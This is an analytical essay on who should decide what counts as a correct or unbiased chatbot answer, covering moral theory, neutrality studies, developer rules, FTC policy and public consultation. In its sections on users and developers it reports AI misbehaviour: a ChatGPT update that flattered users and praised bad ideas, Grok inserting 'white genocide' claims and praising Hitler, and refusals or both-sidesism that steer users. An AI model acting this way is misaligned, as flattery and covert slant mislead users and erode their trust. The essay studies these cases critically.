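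Constructivists tie moral truth to what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), holds that moral questions have answers "because there are correct procedures for arriving at them". A realist would say instead that the procedures are correct because they track truths that exist independently. John Rawls suggested choosing principles of justice without knowing one's own position in society. In the case of the ageing father, the test would be which rule people would choose if they did not know whether they would be the parent or the child, so an answer that suited only the children would be biased.

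A vote among crowd workers is also a procedure, but a poor substitute for this one, because the raters know their own positions and usually don't have to give reasons. Some critics say Korsgaard's argument tacitly relies on the realist premise that humanity has value. If so, a fair procedure cannot be all that makes an answer correct.

Expressivists deny that moral claims report facts. In their view, someone who says that slavery is wrong expresses an attitude towards it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* describes a similar theory of truth, on which calling a claim true expresses agreement with it. On these views, people who call the chatbot's answer correct are agreeing with it, and people who call it morally biased are expressing disapproval. Expressing disapproval is different from saying that one disapproves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral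 Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains that saying so states a belief about oneself, which can be true or false.

Van Roojen (2015) notes in *Expressivism* that most expressivists today want to vindicate everyday moral practice. That practice includes telling people they are wrong, so an expressivist need not treat every answer as equally good, and can call the chatbot's answer mistaken even when every rater accepts it.

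Developers can identify some biases without settling what makes an output correct. Suppose a chatbot tells daughters to take their fathers in but tells sons in the same position that they need not. Most realists, constructivists and expressivists would object, and so would a relativist, unless the group's own standards assign the duty to daughters. Bias is harder to identify when the chatbot gives everyone the same answer and some people reject it. They might mean that the answer is false, that it is foreign to their community, that no fair procedure would produce it, or that they are against it. A developer that says it has corrected the bias should explain which of these complaints it has addressed.

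### Moral experts

Developers often ask doctors to label scans, so they might ask moral philosophers to label moral questions. Sceptics doubt that anyone has the necessary expertise. Moral philosophers disagree with one another about as deeply as other people do, and some studies suggest that they are just as prone to bias. We also have only moral judgements, usually our own, to check a supposed moral expert against, whereas we can check a weather forecaster against the weather. Hospital ethics committees have authority, but sceptics say it comes from their legal role and their knowledge of medicine and the rules.

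Defenders of moral expertise answer that a lack of agreement does not rule out knowledge. The columnist Marilyn vos Savant, for example, knew the solution to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, even while thousands of readers wrote to say she was wrong. They are right, but her critics could have settled the matter by playing the game a few hundred times, and no comparable test exists for what someone owes an ageing father. Philosophers can still help by finding contradictions in a set of labels or pointing out considerations that the guidelines overlook. This is a good reason to consult them, but a weak reason to treat their verdicts as ground truth.

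### Neutrality

Developers may therefore prefer not to take sides. They could train a chatbot to have no effect on people's political opinions. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) objects that such a chatbot would have to hide good arguments and important facts, since these sometimes ought to change people's minds. He proposes "maximum equal approval" instead. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the share who say so should be the same on both sides.

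*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 7,434 people in the US. Participants stated their position on issues such as gun control and immigration, read AI answers and said how much they approved of each. The researchers converted the replies to a scale from 0 to 1. The balanced answers contained a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. The table gives averages over 20 issues.

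| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The definition first rules out any answer if another one does better with one side and at least as well with the other. This eliminates Grok's answer, which is as even as the balanced one but less popular with both sides. The definition then selects the remaining answer with the smallest gap, which is the balanced one. The researchers applied the definition separately to each issue, and the balanced answer won on 60% of them.

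Balance reduced approval only a little on average, but on abortion the conservative side's approval of the balanced answer was 26% lower than its approval of an answer on its own side. One participant rejected the balanced answer about school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

A critic might object that equal approval favours the status quo when one side has much more power. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule gives a small group as much weight as a large one, and that people often dispute which side is the powerful one. To decide which positions count as sides, they suggest a method that guarantees a place to any sufficiently united group above a certain size. With four places and 1,000 people, the threshold would be 250. A view that only 50 people hold has no such guarantee, even if it is right, which should worry a realist.

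Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no answer can be fully neutral. The political centre is also a position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. There are also technical obstacles, because models learn from biased data and raters. But Fisher and colleagues agree with Raz that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they compare eight ways to approximate it.

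| Approximation | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer | People may not learn what their rights are |
| Avoidance | It offers related facts instead | Stating the current school budget may look like endorsing it |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Answers get long, and someone has to decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The answer may still influence people |
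| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | It cannot adapt to what a user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leanings | It may reinforce them |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's leanings | Users who know about a bias can still be swayed by it |
| Diversity | Many systems with different leanings coexist | Contradictory answers may confuse people |

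Some of these approximations of neutrality conflict. A system that mirrors each user cannot also give everyone the same answer, so a company's claim that its chatbot is neutral means very little unless the company explains which approximation it uses.

Presenting several views can also mislead when the evidence is one-sided, because it makes a weak position look like a serious alternative. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism". In their test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers about universal human rights, where the researchers thought a direct answer was appropriate. The exact figure is uncertain because another AI model classified the answers, and human checkers reached only 75% agreement.

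Maximum equal approval could have the same fault. Suppose someone asks if human activity is warming the climate. A plain "yes" gets an approval of 0.9 from one side and 0.4 from the other, while a vague answer gets 0.6 from both. Neither answer gets higher approval from both sides, so the rule selects the vague one, although the plain one is true. Stray and colleagues accept that approval is not truth. They apply their definition to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and not to purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They also expect people to give misleading arguments lower approval, which would push answers towards the facts, but they have not yet tested this.

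The restriction is sensible but hard to apply, because most political questions mix facts with values, and people disagree about which sources to trust. A good answer on carbon taxes could state plainly that burning fossil fuels warms the planet and give the range of forecasts of a tax's effects. It could then explain why people who accept all of this still disagree about who should pay.

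## Who should decide what counts as correct

The company that built a chatbot usually decides which facts its answer on carbon taxes should state plainly and which opinions it should include. Experts, users, the wider public, governments and the people an AI system affects can also claim a say, and each group has had one somewhere.

### Developers

Developers know their systems best, and the law holds them responsible for what they build. Anthropic relies on this responsibility in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave. When Anthropic, its customers and its users disagree about safety, Anthropic gets the final say. It writes that it has this role because current laws and norms make it responsible for the model, not because it has special wisdom. That responsibility is a good reason for Anthropic to make the decisions, but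 the decisions can still be wrong.

OpenAI has published its rules, the Model Spec, since 2024. OpenAI's instructions override those of a business that builds on the model, which override the user's. On contested topics the model should describe the main views fairly, though it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. The December 2025 version, which the ACLU (2026) quotes, tells the model to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources". Someone at OpenAI still has to decide which sources are reliable. Anthropic's constitution relies more on explaining its reasons. It compares the model to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people of every political persuasion and mostly keeps their own political views private.

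Published rules give outsiders a standard to hold the developer to, but in many cases they don't settle which answer is correct. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that put two legitimate principles in conflict. They gave the requests to 12 leading models, whose answers differed substantially on more than 70,000. The three AI models they used to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's rules also often disagreed.

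Developers can also change their rules whenever they like. Musk's xAI markets its chatbot, Grok, as a truth-seeking companion. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and started to publish the instructions. That July, a user asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilisation was, and it answered misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, which Musk has long worried about.

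For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), the New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, although about a third had moved to the left. Earlier that week Grok had praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and blamed instructions that had told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

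Yet in Stray and colleagues' approval test, Grok's ordinary answers were almost equally popular with conservatives and liberals. The complaint about Grok must therefore be about its owner's control as well as any slant in its answers. Even if the answers were perfectly balanced today, the owner could change them overnight, and users could do nothing except leave.

### Experts

Experts have an obvious claim to decide what is correct where a mistake is dangerous and most people couldn't spot it. In 2025 OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health clinicians about how ChatGPT should respond to people who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. The clinicians wrote model answers and rated the system's answers. OpenAI then estimated that the share of answers falling short of its standards had dropped by 65% to 80%.

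That is a large improvement by the company's own measure. But when several clinicians rated the same answer, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Some of this disagreement probably came from their values, as it did among the three experts in the previous section. A doctor knows how much of a painkiller is dangerous, but medical training doesn't settle whether a chatbot should tell an anonymous adult that dose. The clinicians were also only advisers, because OpenAI chose them and decided what to do with their ratings.

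### Users

People usually know best what they want from an answer, and those who disagree about manners or religion don't need the same chatbot. Many chatbots let users choose a tone or write standing instructions. A woman who wants advice about her ageing father that fits her Confucian upbringing can ask for it without imposing it on other users.

When users rate a chatbot's replies, they also influence the answers that other people get. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and praised obviously bad ideas. In early tests, users had liked it, but some expert testers thought that it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released it. Within days it withdrew the update and admitted that the ratings had weakened its safeguard against flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec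 already included a rule against sycophancy, which critics could cite.

It also matters which users a developer listens to. For the PRISM project (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. They found that the choice of participants could change which models ranked highest.

A bigger problem is that an output often affects someone other than the user. If the users of a CV-screening system, who are employers, decide what counts as a good candidate, applicants get no say in the standard they have to meet. Personalisation only makes it easier for each employer to set its own standard.

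### The public

If a few companies' systems advise hundreds of millions of people, the public has a claim to help write the rules. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population in age, sex, income and region, proposed 1,127 principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's suggestions. The researchers turned the popular ones into a "public constitution", about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the system accessible to people with disabilities.

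The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two were about equally capable and users found them equally helpful, but the model trained on the public's version showed less bias in all nine of the social categories tested, which included race, sex and disability. Public input may therefore have made the model fairer. But the method left out principles that divided the participants, and these are the questions on which a developer most needs somebody else's authority. For example, one proposal would have put the common good above individual rights, and another was nearly the opposite.

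Anthropic also decided how much of the result to use. It added one principle from the exercise, about disability, to the constitution for its next generation of models. OpenAI kept the same control in 2025, when it asked about 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to contentious requests. It found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some rules but declined other changes, such as allowing political messages tailored to particular groups. Both companies published what they had done, which is better than keeping the results private, but the participants could only make suggestions, and the companies made the decisions.

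### Affected people

The general public's views may also be a poor guide to what the people most exposed to a system want. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK that compared welfare recipients with other people. Participants chose between a human official who might take, for example, eight weeks and an AI system that would decide sooner but with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting a claim.

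Many people would give up a little accuracy for a quicker decision, but benefit recipients were significantly more reluctant to do so than non-recipients. Non-recipients who were asked to predict recipients' choices overestimated how far recipients would trust the AI system, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients predicted non-recipients' choices more accurately. Telling people that they could appeal to a human official raised trust in the system only slightly.

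In the US survey, which matched the general population, about 20% of participants received benefits. When a group is this small a share of the sample, the overall result can hide its opinion. Suppose that 75% of non-recipients would accept the AI system but only 25% of recipients would. The poll would show 65% in favour (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25%), and a minister could truthfully say that nearly two thirds of the public supported the system, even though three quarters of recipients rejected it. Mengchen Dong, who led the study, calls it a "dangerous assumption" that the average opinion represents everyone with a stake. The choices were hypothetical, so they don't show how people would behave with a real claim, but they are good evidence that officials shouldn't guess what recipients want.

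Some organisations let the people affected by a rule design it. *WeBuildAI* (Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and had to decide which organisation should get each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff compared pairs of possible recipients, and the researchers used their choices to model each participant's priorities. For each donation, every model ranked the recipients, and a voting rule combined the rankings. When the researchers replayed past donations, they found that the new rule would have sent more food to poorer areas without making volunteers drive further.

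But the participants had already agreed that the purpose was to give food away. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to scoring applicants at all, and the city went ahead. Officials can reply that benefit recipients aren't neutral judges of how strictly to check claims, since taxpayers bear the cost of fraud. This is a fair objection to letting recipients decide alone, but a weaker one to the survey, where they were weighing a longer wait against a wrongful rejection, both of which they would suffer themselves.

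### Governments

A democratic government can claim to represent both taxpayers and benefit recipients. Voters can remove it, and it can force a developer to comply. The US government has recently used two executive orders to influence what AI systems say.

President Trump signed the first, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. It requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites Gemini's pictures of the founding fathers as an example of the problem. Suppliers can meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. The order also names ideas it objects to. Three digital rights groups quote the list in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026): "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic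 racism". A model that avoided only these ideas would satisfy few of the definitions of neutrality in the previous section. The three groups still accept that the order may be lawful, because a government can generally choose what it buys.

The second order, from December 2025, told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to explain when federal law overrides state AI laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC had 90 days to do this, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026). On 1 July 2026, after that deadline, its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comment on a proposed policy statement (FTC, 2026).

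The FTC's proposed policy statement applies the ordinary law on deceiving consumers to the design of AI systems. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, explains the reasoning.

1. Companies sell AI systems as tools that try to give the best answer they can.
2. Consumers come to expect this. By one developer's figures, they accept outputs without further checks over 90% of the time.
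3. A company that deliberately steers a system towards some other aim, without saying so, is therefore likely to deceive them.
4. The company's motive makes no difference, even if it was obeying a state law.

The FTC's examples of deception include a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts, and a company that alters outputs to avoid liability under Colorado's rules on automated decisions. The FTC concludes that federal law overrides a state law that requires companies to deceive people. *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, by the law firm Reed Smith, quotes the FTC as saying that such a law "obviously conflicts" with the ban on deception. Honest mistakes don't count as deception, and the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) notes that the FTC also doesn't object to blocking illegal content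 or cyberattacks.

A company can avoid the problem by telling people what it has done. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains that a line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough and that the notice must be more prominent the further the system departs from what people expect. A vendor of hiring software might comply by stating on every results page that its scores balance predicted performance against equal selection rates.

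This option weakens the FTC's case against state laws. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, points out that the vendor could obey both laws by adjusting its scores as a state required and disclosing the adjustment as the FTC required, so the laws don't conflict. Sayyed, who once ran the FTC's policy planning office, supports much of the proposal, including the demand for prominent disclosure. But he says that the FTC needs evidence of how consumers interpret slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", and that it applies its principle selectively. An undisclosed safety refusal also steers a user away from what she wanted, yet the FTC's warnings are mostly about left-wing aims.

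An even-handed version of the rule would be useful, and it would seem to cover Grok, whose "truth-seeking" slogan appears in the marketing that the FTC quotes. A late-night post in which the owner promises to fix an answer is not a prominent and lasting disclosure.

Civil rights groups have a different objection. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other organisations, says that the FTC cites no documented case of a company deceiving anyone by trying to comply with civil rights law. It fears that companies will stop correcting discrimination because doing so might get them into trouble. It also observes that businesses both sell AI systems to consumers and use them on consumers. This exposes a gap in the FTC's theory, which protects the expectations of whoever uses the system. If a landlord's software rejects Black applicants and accepts similar white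 ones, it may be doing what the landlord expected, in which case the theory would not protect the rejected applicants.

The ACLU separates speech from conduct. It regards a developer's rules about what a chatbot may say as editorial choices that the US Constitution protects, like a newspaper's. Refusing someone a job or a flat because of her race is conduct, which states may forbid whether a person or a program does it. This helpful distinction suggests that governments should have more authority over decisions about people than over answers to questions. However, some systems do both. For example, a chatbot that advises a landlord which tenant to choose produces text that may cause discrimination.

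The three digital rights groups object most to the idea that a model starts with accurate outputs, which developers then distort. Before a language model can answer questions, people have to choose which answers to reward, so there is no unaltered version to go back to. The groups compare the proposal to a rule that newspapers must carry a warning if an agency thinks they put ideology ahead of the truth. A later government could use the same power against what models say about vaccines or climate science.

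The health-care algorithm shows that even when a system only produces numbers, its accuracy depends on what it is supposed to predict. The repaired version predicted who needed care better but presumably predicted spending slightly worse, so whether the repair suppressed accuracy depends on what the hospital wanted to know. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate. It is right about this case but not about every correction, since raising the predictions for Black students above their recorded graduation rate would make those predictions less accurate.

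Opposition came from the right as well as the left. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state laws but rejects "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, thinks the statement would violate the Constitution.

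A more supportive comment, FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), asks the FTC to go further. FDD, a national security think tank, wants chatbots to tell users when an answer relies heavily on the state media of hostile countries. It cites a May 2026 study in *Nature*, which found that language models give more favourable coverage to countries with little press freedom. If so, governments that control their own media already influence what American chatbots answer, without passing any law on AI. China also regulates chatbots directly, and since 2023 it has required public ones to uphold "core socialist values". The Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

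At the end of August 2026, the official record still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. Even in final form, the statement would create no new duties, because a policy statement is the least binding kind of guidance an agency issues, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) explains.

### Reasons and procedures that opponents could accept

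Some philosophers ask how anyone could decide for people who disagree. Reuben Binns, in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), considers an organisation that uses an algorithm to make decisions about people. The algorithm contains assumptions about what counts as evidence and what is fair. If the person affected rejects those assumptions, the organisation cannot justify the decision to them by explaining that the algorithm followed those assumptions. Binns borrows a test from political philosophy called public reason, which requires rules that bind everyone to have a justification that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook.

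Suppose a lender marks applicants down because their friends have defaulted. It can't justify this just by saying that the data support it, since an applicant may accept the data and still think it wrong to judge her by her friends. The lender needs a reason that she could accept without first sharing its view of fairness. Her complaints must meet the same standard, so she can't demand that the lender consult her horoscope, because the lender would have to share her belief in astrology to accept that demand.

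Public reason suits lenders and welfare agencies, which impose their decisions on people. Its requirements are less clear for a chatbot that gives a woman advice about her father, because she can ignore the advice. Someone also has to decide who is reasonable, and a government allowed to exclude unreasonable views has a strong incentive to find its opponents unreasonable.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, relies more on fair procedures. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into their systems. Even if developers found the true theory, other people would disagree with it, and the developers would be imposing it on them. He considers three ways to find shared principles: identifying values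 that already have wide support, such as human rights; applying Rawls's test of what people would choose without knowing their own position in society; and combining people's opinions through voting or discussion.

Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues later tested the second of these in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023). They had 2,508 people play a game in which members of a group harvested trees, some from much better land than others. Each participant chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off player or increase the group's total harvest. People who didn't yet know which land they would get were more likely to choose help for the worst-off, and they tended to keep that choice after they found out. The experiment shows that the method can influence real choices, but the game involved none of the religious or political loyalties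 that make actual disputes hard.

Powerful groups can also capture a fair procedure. In 2017 the US telecommunications regulator asked the public whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them in support of repeal, and one college student had submitted another 7.7 million against it.

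Capture can be much less blatant, because whoever organises a consultation chooses the question, the participants and the information they receive. Anthropic asked the public what principles a chatbot should follow, and Amsterdam asked its council how to improve Smart Check, but neither invited the participants to decide whether to have the system. An organiser can reduce this danger by letting an independent body choose the participants and by promising in advance to give public reasons for every recommendation it rejects. Unless someone else could overrule the organiser, however, it would still be the judge of its own reasons.

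Even if a powerful group captures a procedure, that doesn't strengthen the case for having none, because without one the company already decides alone. A moral realist would insist that a perfectly fair vote could still produce a wrong answer. But Gabriel's argument is about who may impose an answer on people who reject it, and someone can be right about slavery or taxes without having that authority.

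### Comparing the claims

The six claimants differ in how much they know, whether people have agreed to let them decide, how much they suffer from mistakes, and whether anyone can remove them.

| Claimant | Competence | Consent | Exposure to harm | Removability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | High on how the system works, ordinary on values | Users accept the terms, but other people don't | Lawsuits and lost customers | Users can switch, but job applicants usually can't |
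| Experts | High within their field | Depends on who appointed them | Usually low | Whoever appointed them can replace them |
| Users | High on their own aims, often low on the facts | Strong for answers only they will read | High when the output is about them | Not needed for their own choices |
| The public | Mixed, but people can learn | Strong if the sample is fair and the result binds | Spread thinly | A new panel can replace the old one |
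| Affected people | High on what errors do to them | Strong from those who chose a representative | Highest | Only if they can choose their representatives |
| Governments | Can hire experts, but may want favourable answers | Through elections, where these are free | Low for the officials | At elections, but not before |

Nobody does well on every criterion, and how much each criterion matters depends on the output. For a question about a benefit deadline, competence is nearly all that matters, and there is no reason to hold a vote. For advice on a private matter, the user's consent matters most, as long as nobody else gets hurt. When a system makes decisions about people who can't refuse it, they need a say in the standard and a way to contest the result, because they bear the consequences of its mistakes.

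On contested questions of value, nobody who claims the right to decide can prove their competence to the others, so it matters more that people can remove whoever decides. By this test, an elected government has an advantage over Musk. But a government that controls what chatbots say about politics can use them to win the next election, so the same test also counts against giving it that power. Having several developers with different published rules is safer, because people who distrust one can use another, though this doesn't help Juan, whose ten employers all bought the same software.

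Most real decisions can also be divided among the groups that claim the right to make them. For police facial recognition, engineers can say how many false matches and missed suspects each threshold would produce for each ethnic group. Someone must then choose how many innocent people to put at risk for each burglar caught. Police chiefs made that choice themselves and reversed it a month later. Parliament could instead set the limit in public, after hearing from people like Choudhury, and require the police to argue for any change.
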